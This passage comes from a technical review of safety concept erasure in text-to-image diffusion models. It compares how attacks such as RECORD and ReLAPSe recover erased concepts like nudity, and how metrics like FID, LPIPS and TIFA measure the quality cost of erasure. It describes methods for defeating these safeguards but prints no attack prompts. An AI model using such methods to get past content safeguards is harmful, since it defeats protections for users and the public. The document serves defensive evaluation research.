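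STEREO, which also trains against adversarial prompts, had a recovery rate of only 3.7 per cent in the object tests described earlier. It may be stronger than AdvUnlearn, but those tests didn't include ReLAPSe or ZIUM. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* proposes CeFlune and reports that five attacks, one of which changes the starting noise instead of the prompt, succeeded less often on average against it than against the other methods compared. CeFlune's developers ran this comparison, so it needs an independent repeat.

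### Weak points throughout the prompt space

AdvUnlearn's failure against newer attacks suggests that a developer may block many prompts and still miss others that work. Results from RECORD, another attack on tuned models, support this. Its developers studied the prompt-embedding space, which contains every possible value of the vectors that the image network receives as its prompt. They found that any random point in this space had other points near it that brought the erased concept back.

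They also compared the tuned models with the original Stable Diffusion model and traced the weakness to the original. On this account, tuning changes how the model responds to the concept's name and nearby inputs, but the model still inherits many other inputs that produce the same pictures. Training against a list of known attacks would then block only a few of a very large number of such inputs.

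Content recovered with freely chosen vectors may not be recoverable with a written prompt, because a prompt must come from a sequence of tokens and can reach only some of the points in the space. Choosing the vectors freely also gives an attacker a lot of room to supply information. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a prompt becomes 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers, compared with 16,384 in the latent. A recovery from freely chosen vectors is therefore weaker evidence that the model retained the knowledge than a recovery from words.

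RECORD also finds written prompts, and its reported success rates are ten times those of the best earlier attack. A tenfold increase is possible only where the earlier attack succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time, so RECORD can't have that advantage in general over attacks like UnlearnDiffAtk, most of whose results are well above 10 per cent.

### Newer architectures

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model from 2022. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025), Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested erasure on FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so methods that edit those layers don't transfer directly. The researchers adapted ESD and several other methods for FLUX and compared them with their own, which switches off selected neurons.

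On FLUX, ESD reduced the detection rate for ordinary prompts about nudity by about two-thirds, from 64 per cent with the unmodified model to 22 per cent. It was less effective against prompts from earlier attacks, as it was on Stable Diffusion. On three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the detection rate was between 79 and 83 per cent with the unmodified model and between 45 and 59 per cent with ESD. On P4D prompts, ESD reduced the rate by less than a quarter, from 47 to 36 per cent.

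ESD's low score of 8.5 per cent on MMA-Diffusion prompts is little evidence of resistance, because the unmodified model scored only 9 per cent. Those prompts didn't work well on FLUX. The researchers used a newer version of NudeNet for the P4D and MMA-Diffusion sets and counted bare male chests, so rates from different prompt sets aren't directly comparable.

Some of the older methods barely suppressed nudity on FLUX. With EAP, ordinary prompts still produced it 54 per cent of the time, and on one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts the tuned model produced it 91 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the unmodified model. In a model tuned with ESD, a detector still found comic-book characters such as Superman in 81 per cent of images, even without an attack. These failures may come from the adaptation to FLUX, since neither method was designed for that model.

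The neuron-masking method did much better. It reduced the rate to 4 per cent on ordinary prompts, between 12 and 19 per cent on Ring-A-Bell prompts, and 19 per cent on P4D prompts. It also reduced the rate for the comic-book characters to 10 per cent. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say the method is resistant because it removes connections inside the network instead of adjusting them.

However, all the attack prompts came from published sets, and none had been fitted to the tuned FLUX models. AdvUnlearn also looked robust on Stable Diffusion until researchers tried stronger attacks. An attack designed for the masked FLUX model could succeed more often than these prompts did.

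The methods that best resisted altered prompts on older versions of Stable Diffusion also need testing on newer models. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* lists 22 earlier erasure methods. Their developers had tested or released code for only six of them on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, and SalUn, AdvUnlearn and STEREO were not among the six.

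## Measuring fidelity, detail and colour

A researcher judging the quality of a recovered image has to compare it with the image the unmodified model generates for the same request. The two images can differ in fidelity, detail and colour.

Suppose a user requests an image of a red-brick church with two towers beside a lake. Fidelity is how closely the image matches what the unmodified model produces for that request. Detail is the fine structure, which here means sharp edges, brick texture, and the right parts and number of towers. A colour shift is a difference in saturation, colour cast or palette.

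A picture can be good in one of these respects and poor in another. A tuned model might draw a sharp picture of a stone bridge, with plenty of detail but little fidelity. It might put the church, towers and lake exactly where the unmodified model puts them, but smear the bricks into a flat surface. Or it might draw the whole scene correctly and sharply, but with greenish bricks under a yellow sky. The last two pictures also lose some fidelity because they differ more from the unmodified model's, but we can only tell why by measuring detail and colour separately.

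The unmodified model renders faces and lettering poorly, and a faithful picture has the same faults, so a picture can have high fidelity and still be poor.

### Comparing two sets of images

The most common measure of how alike two sets of images are is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The program calculates the mean $\mu$ of the features for each set and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. It then combines them:

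$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_1) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_2) - 2\,\text{Tr}\left(\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 3 and 5 and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

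FID compares only the feature statistics of two sets of images. *What FID Hides* (2026) adjusted the pixels of 512 images until their feature statistics matched those of the reference set. The results looked like noise, yet their FID of 24.7 was better than that of real photographs held back for comparison. An image model is unlikely to produce such noise by accident, but the experiment shows that a good FID doesn't guarantee good pictures.

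The number of images also affects the result. When two sets come from the same model, the true distance is zero, but small samples differ a little by chance, and these differences can only push the estimate up because it can't be negative. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the features follow a bell curve, the worst-case bias of the usual calculation grows with the square of the number of features but shrinks only in proportion to the number of images. The paper also cites an earlier example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order. In *Multi-Attributed and Structured Text-to-Face Synthesis* (2021), a face generator's FID fell by 43.3 per cent when the researchers used 1,793 samples instead of 300.

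Because the bias shrinks predictably, researchers can estimate what the FID would be with unlimited images. One version of this method splits 30,000 images into subsets of 10,000 and 20,000, calculates the FID of each, then doubles the second result and subtracts the first. For example, if the true value is 10 and the bias is 40,000 divided by the number of images, the subsets give 14 and 12, and 2 × 12 − 14 = 10. In practice the bias also has smaller terms that this subtraction doesn't remove.

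This correction can't make FID usable for most attack tests, because they produce too few pictures. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used 50 church prompts, so at one picture per prompt, even a perfect attack would recover only 50. A covariance matrix calculated from 50 pictures can capture variation in at most 49 independent directions, while the feature space FID uses has 2,048 dimensions.

The choice of reference images also affects FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and calculated FID against six collections. They varied the denoising steps from 15 to 50 and kept the guidance scale and each prompt's seed fixed. With more steps, ImageReward, a learned quality score, generally rose. FID improved for two collections of faces but got worse for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain many kinds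 of scene.

A possible reason is that FID reflects both the realism of individual images and the variety of the whole set. It correlated more closely with realism for the face collections and with variety for the varied ones. Each correlation was calculated from only eight step settings, and the prompts also differed between collections, so the reference images may not explain the whole effect. Still, a researcher using only COCO would have concluded that extra denoising steps made the pictures worse.

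*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) warns that FID is closely tied to the object categories of ImageNet, Inception's training data, and that scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable. ImageNet has a category for churches but none for painters' styles, so FID may be a better measure when the erased concept is churches than when it is Van Gogh's style.

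Researchers also disagree about how well FID matches human opinion. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber chose it as their main measure in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) because they consider it aligned with human judgement. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that the two correlate poorly, including a case in which diffusion models' faces scored worse on FID than in human ratings.

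### Comparing two single images

LPIPS compares one image with another, so it works with small test sets. A program runs both images through a recognition network and compares the network's activity at each location, layer by layer:

$$d(x, y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(f^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - f^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled activity of layer $l$ at row $h$ and column $w$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's grid. The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplying each feature by its own weight from $w_l$. These weights are learned from human judgements of which of two altered images looks closer to the original.

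LPIPS compares two images at matching locations, so it detects a church whose bricks are smeared, but it also penalises a perfectly drawn church that stands a little further to the left. An altered prompt usually changes the layout even with the same seed, so a recovered church can have a high LPIPS and no visible defects.

DreamSim is less sensitive than LPIPS to exact positions. It compares features of the whole image and was trained on people's choices about which of two pictures looks more like a third. It responds more to the subject, pose and general arrangement, so it is better for judging whether two pictures show a similar scene but worse for detecting a loss of fine texture. A low DreamSim distance with a high LPIPS distance suggests that the scene survived but its position or surface changed.

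Neither measure shows which image is better, because the distance between a sharp image of a church and a blurred one is the same in either direction. A distance also means little without a baseline. Two images that the unmodified model generates from the same prompt with different seeds may already be far apart. If a tuned model's image is no further than that from the unmodified model's, the distance isn't evidence of lower quality.

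### Comparing an image with its prompt

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors $v$ and $u$, and the score is the similarity between their directions, usually multiplied by 100:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 100 \cdot \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

Good CLIP scores are far below 100. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 28.51 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts for Snoopy, the cartoon dog. CLIP compresses the whole image into one vector, which reflects the subject much more than its surface detail. A smeared church can therefore score nearly as well as a sharp one, and the score may not change if a tower is missing.

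The researcher also has to choose which text to compare a recovered image with. The original request is the better choice, because the altered prompt may contain strange wording that doesn't describe a picture. Even then, the score may favour attacks that use CLIP in their search, just as a detector is unreliable for evaluating attacks that used it for guidance.

Question-based checks cover more of the request. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions, and a second model answers them from the image. For the church by the lake, the questions might be whether there is a church, what it is made of, how many towers it has and whether there is a lake. If the picture gets only the number of towers wrong, the score is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. This makes TIFA more useful than CLIPScore for finding missing parts and wrong counts. But it checks only what the prompt mentions, so it usually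 misses defects such as windows that blend into the wall.

The model that answers the questions can also be wrong. *FineGRAIN* (2025) compares VQAScore, another automatic score based on a question about the image, with human judgements of whether an image follows its prompt. The two agreed 57.7 per cent of the time on average, and less than 30 per cent of the time for prompts that asked for written text. The paper's own method reached 67.4 per cent agreement with human judgements. It did nearly as well as people at counting objects, but its judgements differed from theirs on more than half of the surreal images.

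In the same tests, models that answer questions about images often failed to detect distorted anatomy, and sometimes explained it as an optical illusion when they did detect it. For some kinds of failure, they also did worse when they were given the original prompt, because they were more likely to answer that the image matched it. A question-based score may therefore miss some of the defects that a person would notice first.

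### Scores learned from human ratings

Learned aesthetic scores estimate how attractive people would find an image. A common version is a small network that takes CLIP's vector for the image and predicts a rating from 1 to 10. The network doesn't use the prompt, so the crisp picture of a bridge could outscore every picture of the church.

ImageReward was trained on people's choices between images generated for the same prompt. It takes the prompt as an input, so if the prompt asks for a church, a decent image of a church should score higher than a handsome image of a bridge. The score combines the match with the prompt, visible defects and general appeal into one number, so a researcher can't tell from a drop in the score which of these got worse.

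Both kinds of score indicate whether people would like the tuned model's image as much as the unmodified model's. Neither compares the two images with each other, so neither measures fidelity directly. A tuned model that has drifted towards glossy, centred portraits might score higher than the unmodified model while producing quite different images.

### Measuring colour

The simplest colour measure is average saturation. Sadat and colleagues convert each image to HSV, a format that describes a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness, and average the saturation over all pixels. For a pixel with red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$:

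$$S = \frac{\max(R,G,B) - \min(R,G,B)}{\max(R,G,B)}$$

A brick-red pixel with values of 180, 90 and 60 has a saturation of (180 − 60) / 180, or 0.67. A grey pixel has a saturation of zero. Sadat and colleagues also measure contrast as the standard deviation of the pixel values after converting the image to greyscale.

Saturation doesn't measure hue, so swapping the brick pixel's red and blue values turns the church blue but leaves its saturation at 0.67. Very dark pixels can also distort the average, because a pixel with values of 6, 2 and 2 looks black but has the same saturation as the brick.

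A perceptual colour space avoids both problems. In CIELAB, each colour has a lightness $L$, a position $a$ between green and red, and a position $b$ between blue and yellow. Equal distances in this space are meant to look roughly equal to a person. The simplest colour difference is the straight-line distance:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}$$

If the average colour of a wall moves from (60, 10, 15) to (60, 2, 25), the difference is √(64 + 100), or about 12.8. People can usually notice a difference of 2 or 3 when the colours are side by side, so this shift would be easy to see.

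An average can hide changes that cancel out, so a palette distance compares several colours at once. The program groups each image's pixels into a few main colours and calculates the least total movement that turns one palette into the other. The distance also rises when the proportions of the colours change, even if the colours themselves stay the same. Suppose the colours of sky and stone are 40 units apart. If one picture is half sky and the other is 60 per cent sky, with stone filling the rest of each, moving a tenth of the pixels by 40 units gives a distance of 4. Comparing only the church walls would remove this effect, but it requires outlining the walls first.

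Most of the usual quality measures are poor substitutes for a colour measure. In *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026) corrected the exaggerated colours of three image models without retraining them. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the gap between the average saturation of its images and that of real photographs fell from 0.15 to 0.07, but FID changed only from 13.3 to 13.1 and CLIPScore stayed at 28.2. The results for PixArt-Σ were similar. For Hunyuan-DiT, FID fell more clearly, from 22.1 to 19.9, so it sometimes reflects such changes. But a reader couldn't tell from FID alone that colour was the cause.

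Learned preference scores can even rise when an image's colours shift. When Fang and colleagues made real photographs unnaturally vivid by increasing their saturation, ImageReward and three similar scores went up. Fang and colleagues also tested whether each score rated a real photograph above a generated image with less realistic colours. ImageReward did so in 42.7 per cent of pairs, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Four older measures, designed to detect faults in photographs, did so in less than a quarter. This bias also affects Lee and Pak's results, since they used ImageReward as a proxy for quality.

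Fang and colleagues trained their Color Fidelity Metric on about 160,000 real photographs, each with six generated versions made at guidance scales from 7.5 to 30. The metric learned to rank the photograph first and the version made at the highest scale last. It picked the photograph in 80.1 per cent of the pairs and matched human ratings better than the preference scores did.

For safety-tuned models, however, it has two drawbacks. It was trained on distortions caused by a high guidance scale, so it may not detect colour casts with other causes. It also compares colours with those of real photographs rather than those of the unmodified model. Many unmodified models make realistic scenes too vivid, so a tuned model with duller colours could score better because its colours have shifted.

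### Choosing the reference

What FID measures depends on the reference images. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports an FID of 12.18 for a model tuned with ESD, based on 3,000 of its images for ordinary prompts. The reference images came from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, so this FID measures fidelity to that model. Other papers use real photographs as the reference, which measures realism. A tuned model's images can become more like photographs while becoming less like the unmodified model's, so the two kinds of FID should be reported separately.

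Wang and colleagues also use images from before and after erasure, but their sets are smaller. They calculate each FID for an object or character from 800 images (ten for each of 80 prompt templates), and each FID for a painting style from 300 (ten for each of 30 templates). Their scores for objects and styles therefore have different amounts of sampling bias, and neither can be compared directly with the scores in *TRCE*.

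Whether a higher or lower score is better also depends on the study's goal. Wang and colleagues count a lower CLIPScore as success when the prompt names the erased concept, because the image should no longer match the prompt. In a study of recovered images, a lower CLIPScore for the same prompt is a sign that the concept has not fully returned.

LPIPS has a similar complication. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) used 95 adversarial prompts for nudity to measure how well a safety method preserves the unmodified model's images. Their score is 1 − LPIPS, so a higher score means a closer match. One model tuned with DUO suppressed nudity for 92.6 per cent of the prompts, with an average preservation score of 0.70. A more lightly tuned version scored 0.80 but suppressed nudity for only 44.2 per cent. A perfect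 score on these prompts would mean that the tuning had changed nothing, including the nudity, so part of the lighter version's higher score may come from its failures to suppress nudity.

The fidelity of a recovered image is its closeness to the unmodified model's image. Some attack studies instead report the LPIPS distance between the tuned model's images before and after the attack. If a tuned model draws an empty field when asked for a church, this distance is large when an attack recovers an excellent church, and close to zero when the attack fails and the model draws almost the same field again. This distance measures how much the attack changed the tuned model's output, so a low value isn't evidence that the recovered image is good.

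### Separating the prompt from the tuning

Even with the right reference, a drop in quality could mean that the tuning damaged the model's ability to draw a church, or that the altered wording leads any model to draw a worse one. A researcher can separate these causes by running both prompts on both models. The table shows invented scores on a ten-point aesthetic scale.

| Model | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
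|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Safety-tuned | No church | 5.1 |

The recovered church scores 0.9 points less than the unmodified model's church. Changing the prompt alone lowers the unmodified model's score by 0.6 points, to 5.4. The remaining 0.3 points are the difference between the two models on the same altered prompt, so they come from the tuning. Without the unmodified model's score on the altered prompt, the researcher might attribute all 0.9 points to the tuning.

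The tuned model's response to the original prompt belongs in the experiment because it confirms that the tuning suppressed the concept. But its quality score doesn't help to explain the gap. For example, a model asked for a church might produce an attractive picture of a field that scores 6.2, and that score wouldn't measure how well the model can draw churches.

This calculation works only if the images in the other three cells show a church. An attack finds its prompt by testing candidates on the tuned model or on a text encoder, so the unmodified model may draw something else from it. The researcher should compare only prompts and seeds for which all three images contain the concept, and report how many were left out. Otherwise, the averages might cover an easy set of requests for one model and a harder set for the other.

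Scores that take text as input, such as CLIPScore and ImageReward, should compare every image with the original request, even when the prompt used to generate it is different. Otherwise, a drop of 0.6 could come from the scoring model's reaction to strange wording, with no change in the picture.

Estimating the differences precisely also requires enough images. Suppose the models' scores for the same prompt and seed differ by 0.3 on average, and the standard deviation of these differences is 1. With 50 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × 1 / √50, or about 0.28, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.6. With 142 pairs, the margin is about 0.16.

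### Holding the seed and guidance scale fixed

Both models should start from the same seeds, as in Gandikota and colleagues' test of painters' styles. This prevents one model from getting more favourable starting noise, although it doesn't guarantee the same layout once the weights or the prompt change. Using several seeds per prompt also shows how much the scores vary by chance. The sampler and number of steps should match because Lee and Pak's scores changed when only the number of steps changed.

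The guidance scale matters most for colour. Sadat and colleagues explain this by looking at the network's estimate of the finished image at each step. Let $D$ be the estimate with the prompt, and $\Delta$ the difference between the estimates with and without it. Guidance at a scale of $s$ produces:

$$D + (s - 1)\,\Delta$$

They split $\Delta$ into a part that points in the same direction as $D$ and a part at right angles to it. Adding more of the first part multiplies the estimate by a number above one, which pushes its values towards their extremes, like turning up the contrast on a screen. If this part is 5 per cent as long as $D$, a scale of 7.5 multiplies the estimate by 1 + 6.5 × 0.05, or about 1.3, and a scale of 15 multiplies it by 1.7. The part at right angles produces most of the improvement in quality.

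Their method weakens the first part and makes two other changes to guidance. It reduced average saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 in Stable Diffusion XL at a guidance scale of 15, and from 0.36 to 0.27 in version 2.1 at a scale of 10. A test on another model indicated that most of the reduction came from weakening the first part. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) describes the same effect of high guidance but attributes it to redundant information accumulating in the broad, slowly varying parts of the image. Song and Lai's correction reduced the effect in Stable Diffusion XL and versions 2.1, 3.0 and 3.5.

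A study that runs the unmodified model at a scale of 7.5 and the tuned model at 15 could therefore find a colour shift that has nothing to do with safety tuning. According to Fang and colleagues, too low a scale has the opposite effect and fades colours.

Guidance can differ in strength between the two models even at the same scale, because methods such as ESD deliberately change the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, which guidance multiplies. If tuning makes this difference larger, a scale of 7.5 may produce more vivid images than before. This colour shift is a real effect of the tuning, but simply lowering the scale may restore the unmodified model's colours. Comparing both models at several scales would test this.

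## What safety tuning costs in ordinary image quality

A recovered image comes from a tuned model, so it can have faults that the altered prompt didn't cause. If the model blurs dogs and miscounts vases when the prompt is harmless, a recovered church will probably have similar faults. Tests on harmless prompts measure these faults before any attack. In these tests, the models that best resist attack are often the most damaged.

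### Training against adversarial prompts

ESD trains a model to suppress a concept using only the concept's name. Adversarial training, a defence first developed for image classifiers, also uses other inputs that still produce the concept. It searches for an input that makes the current model draw the concept, updates the weights to suppress the concept for that input, and then repeats the search on the updated model.

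Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used this approach to build AdvUnlearn. They first added adversarial training to ESD and changed nothing else. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity from 73.24 to 43.48 per cent, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. ESD's loss has no term that protects ordinary images, so they added one:

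$$L = L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde{c}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \tilde{c})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first term is ESD's loss for the adversarial input $c'$. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises any difference between the tuned and unmodified networks' predictions for a harmless prompt $\tilde{c}$. The harmless prompts come from a list of 243, each consisting of "a photo of" and the name of an object.

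The new protective term lowered FID to 19.88, but the attack success rate rose back to 64.79 per cent. Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net worked much better, with a success rate of 21.13 per cent and an FID of 19.34. The protective term was still necessary, because plain ESD applied to the text encoder cut the attack success rate to 3.52 per cent but gave an FID of 59.10.

A developer can choose a point on this trade-off by changing $\gamma$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 improved CLIPScore from 28.2 to about 30 but increased the attack success rate from 13.18 to 36.63 per cent. The list of harmless prompts also affects the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove prompts that might lead to nudity. Without this filter, the attack success rate was 38.03 per cent instead of 21.13, and FID was slightly better, at 18.85. Some of the removed prompts had presumably protected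 images close to nudity.

The repeated search also makes training slow. Each update took about 79 seconds on one graphics card, so the full 1,000 updates took nearly 22 hours. A shorter search cut the total to under three and a half hours, with a success rate of 28.87 per cent and an FID of 19.92.

In *R.A.C.E*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) also added adversarial training to ESD, but they used a search that takes less compute and kept training the U-Net. For nudity, their method, RACE, lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 80 to 47 per cent and raised FID from 18.88 to 25.16. For churches, the success rate fell from 68 to 38 per cent and FID rose from 19.68 to 23.92. Suppressing Van Gogh's style raised FID much less, from 19.16 to 20.65, and cut the success rate from 36 to 4 per cent. These FIDs come from 5,000 images each and AdvUnlearn's from 10,000, so the two sets aren't comparable.

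Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss of quality. For nudity and objects, ESD changes layers outside cross-attention, which may do more harm than the changes it makes for styles. RACE also suppresses inputs close to the concept's name, some of which may belong to other concepts. Consistent with the second reason, a classifier recognised other objects less often after RACE than after plain ESD. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 53 per cent when the erased concept was a church, and from 57 to 41 per cent when it was a parachute.

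Two variants of RACE also traded image quality against robustness to attack. For nudity, penalising changes to the weights improved FID only slightly, from 25.16 to 24.42, and the attack success rate rose from 47 to 62 per cent. Erasing three related words along with "nudity" raised FID to 30.97, but lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by just one percentage point and P4D's from 49 to 42 per cent.

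### The trade-off on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhang and colleagues compared AdvUnlearn with other methods for suppressing nudity. They used UnlearnDiffAtk as the attack and measured image quality on 10,000 images generated from harmless captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Model | Attack success rate, % | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100 | 16.70 | 31.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89 | 16.86 | 30.8 |
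| SPM | 91.55 | 17.48 | 31.0 |
| UCE | 79.58 | 17.10 | 30.9 |
| ESD | 73.24 | 18.18 | 30.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13 | 19.34 | 29.0 |
| SalUn | 11.27 | 33.62 | 28.7 |

FID here uses real photographs as its reference, so it measures realism. The four methods least resistant to attack reduced realism only slightly, while SalUn's FID was twice that of the unmodified model. AdvUnlearn kept most of the realism and still blocked most attacks.

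As Zhang and colleagues say, AdvUnlearn's FID is significantly better than SalUn's. They say the same of its CLIPScore, but the two methods' scores differ by only 0.3. AdvUnlearn's images look much more like photographs than SalUn's, but they may match their prompts hardly any better.

Suppressing objects and styles harms image quality less than suppressing nudity. For Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn reduced the attack success rate to 2 per cent with an FID of 16.96, almost the same as the unmodified model's. For churches, the figures were 6 per cent and 18.06. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough for styles and objects, whereas training more layers kept improving resistance for nudity. SalUn did not damage image quality when suppressing churches, with an FID of 17.38, but the attack succeeded on 62 per cent of prompts, so it lost most of the resistance it had shown for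 nudity.

These results date from 2024 and cover one main attack. A newer attack, ReLAPSe, has since recovered nudity for more than 90 per cent of prompts on models tuned with AdvUnlearn and more than half on models tuned with SalUn. SalUn's loss of image quality therefore did not bring lasting resistance to attacks.

Newer methods claim to avoid the trade-off. *AEGIS* attributes it to using a single word to represent a concept. Words with related meanings lead the network to similar noise predictions, but the chosen word may lie at the edge of the group. For example, suppressing "church" might barely affect "chapel" or "cathedral" unless the weights change enough to degrade unrelated images. AEGIS uses training to compute a target nearer the middle of the group. It also pulls the weights back towards their original values, except where this would undo the erasure.

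With this kind of target, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity fell from 76.05 to 26.06 per cent for ESD and from 64.79 to 5.63 per cent for AdvUnlearn. However, the 64.79 per cent matches the version of AdvUnlearn that trains the U-Net. The attack's success rate was already down to 21.13 per cent for the version that trains the text encoder, so the gain over the best version of AdvUnlearn is smaller.

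*TEA* proposes a faster way to tune the text encoder. It pairs each prompt that contains the concept being removed with a similar prompt that doesn't, such as "a church beside a lake" and "a house beside a lake". A second network learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their token vectors, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Another loss term keeps the harmless prompts' vectors near their original values. Training takes seconds, and *TEA* reports the lowest attack success rate of the methods it compares on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with image quality preserved. It also reports that the adversarial training in AdvUnlearn, a rival method, degrades images, and other researchers' measurements support this.

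### Errors that FID and CLIPScore miss

Ahn and Jung's DES seemed to suppress nudity with almost no loss of ordinary image quality. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using TIFA, the question-based check. They had every model generate one image for each of 4,081 prompts, and an AI model that can read images answered 25,829 questions about each model's set. The table includes SAGE, their own method. The last three columns give TIFA scores for particular kinds of question.

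| Model | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | Food | Counting | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 79.9 |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 83.5 | 61.1 | 79.6 |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 79.9 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 79.4 | 61.9 | 73.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 64.6 |
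| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 62.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 69.5 |

DES has a better FID than the unmodified model, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower overall and 13 points lower for food. FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, so it may improve if a model draws a convincing sandwich when asked for an apple pie. AdvUnlearn's TIFA score fell by 13.2 points overall, and it got more than half of the counting questions wrong.

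The case against CLIPScore is weaker than the paper's title suggests. CLIPScore ranks the eight models in the table in the same order as TIFA. But the differences in CLIPScore look small, such as a drop from 26.5 to 25.5, and they don't show that the errors are concentrated in certain subjects. When Yousaf and colleagues calculated CLIPScore separately for each category of DES's images, it stayed near 30 even for food.

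Safety tuning also lowered scores on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, colours and numbers. The average score was 60.8 for the unmodified model, 56.7 after tuning with DES, 54.2 with AdvUnlearn and 36.2 with MACE. The model tuned with AdvUnlearn still drew a single object in 96.3 per cent of cases, compared with 98.1 per cent before tuning, but its score for drawing two objects together fell from 34.9 to 20.5.

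AdvUnlearn lost 15 points on TIFA's colour questions, but its colour score on GenEval was 72.9, almost equal to the unmodified model's 73.4. GenEval's colour prompts name one object and its colour, whereas TIFA's prompts often describe a whole scene. The tuned model may still produce the right colours but apply them to the wrong objects. Both benchmarks check only whether an object has the requested colour, so neither would detect a yellow cast over the whole picture.

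The tuned models had more trouble with longer prompts. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, the unmodified model scored 56.1, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. A tuned model is therefore more likely to fail when asked for a red-brick church with two towers beside a lake than when asked simply for a church.

The same paper reports average attack success rates of 1.0 per cent for DES and 0.4 per cent for AdvUnlearn across five prompt sets. Most of these tests reused existing adversarial prompts, so the results don't conflict with ReLAPSe's success against AdvUnlearn. They also don't show how well DES would resist an attack designed for it.

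### Contracted prompt embeddings

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage from DES, AdvUnlearn and similar methods to the text encoder. Tuning moves the vectors of harmless prompts, known as embeddings, closer together, so the image network receives less distinct inputs for different requests. The researchers measure the spread of $B$ embeddings $z^{(i)}$, each scaled to length one, as their average squared distance from their mean $\bar{z}$:

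$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z^{(i)} - \bar{z}\rVert_2^2$$

For two prompts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of $s$, the spread is $(1-s)/2$. If tuning raises the similarity between "two dogs" and "three dogs" from 0.5 to 0.6, the spread falls from 0.25 to 0.20, which is 80 per cent of its original value. On the TIFA prompts, DES kept 80 per cent of the original spread and AdvUnlearn about 72 per cent.

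Tuning can also change which prompts have the most similar embeddings. To measure this, the researchers list each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after tuning, then divide the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If three of five neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The average overlap was 0.52 for DES and 0.50 for AdvUnlearn.

Within DES, the categories that lost the most spread or overlap also tended to have the largest drops in TIFA (correlations of −0.86 for spread and −0.90 for overlap). These correlations cover only 11 categories from one model, so they don't show that the contraction caused the errors. Overlap also doesn't explain the difference between methods, because DES and AdvUnlearn have nearly the same overlap but TIFA scores 8.5 points apart.

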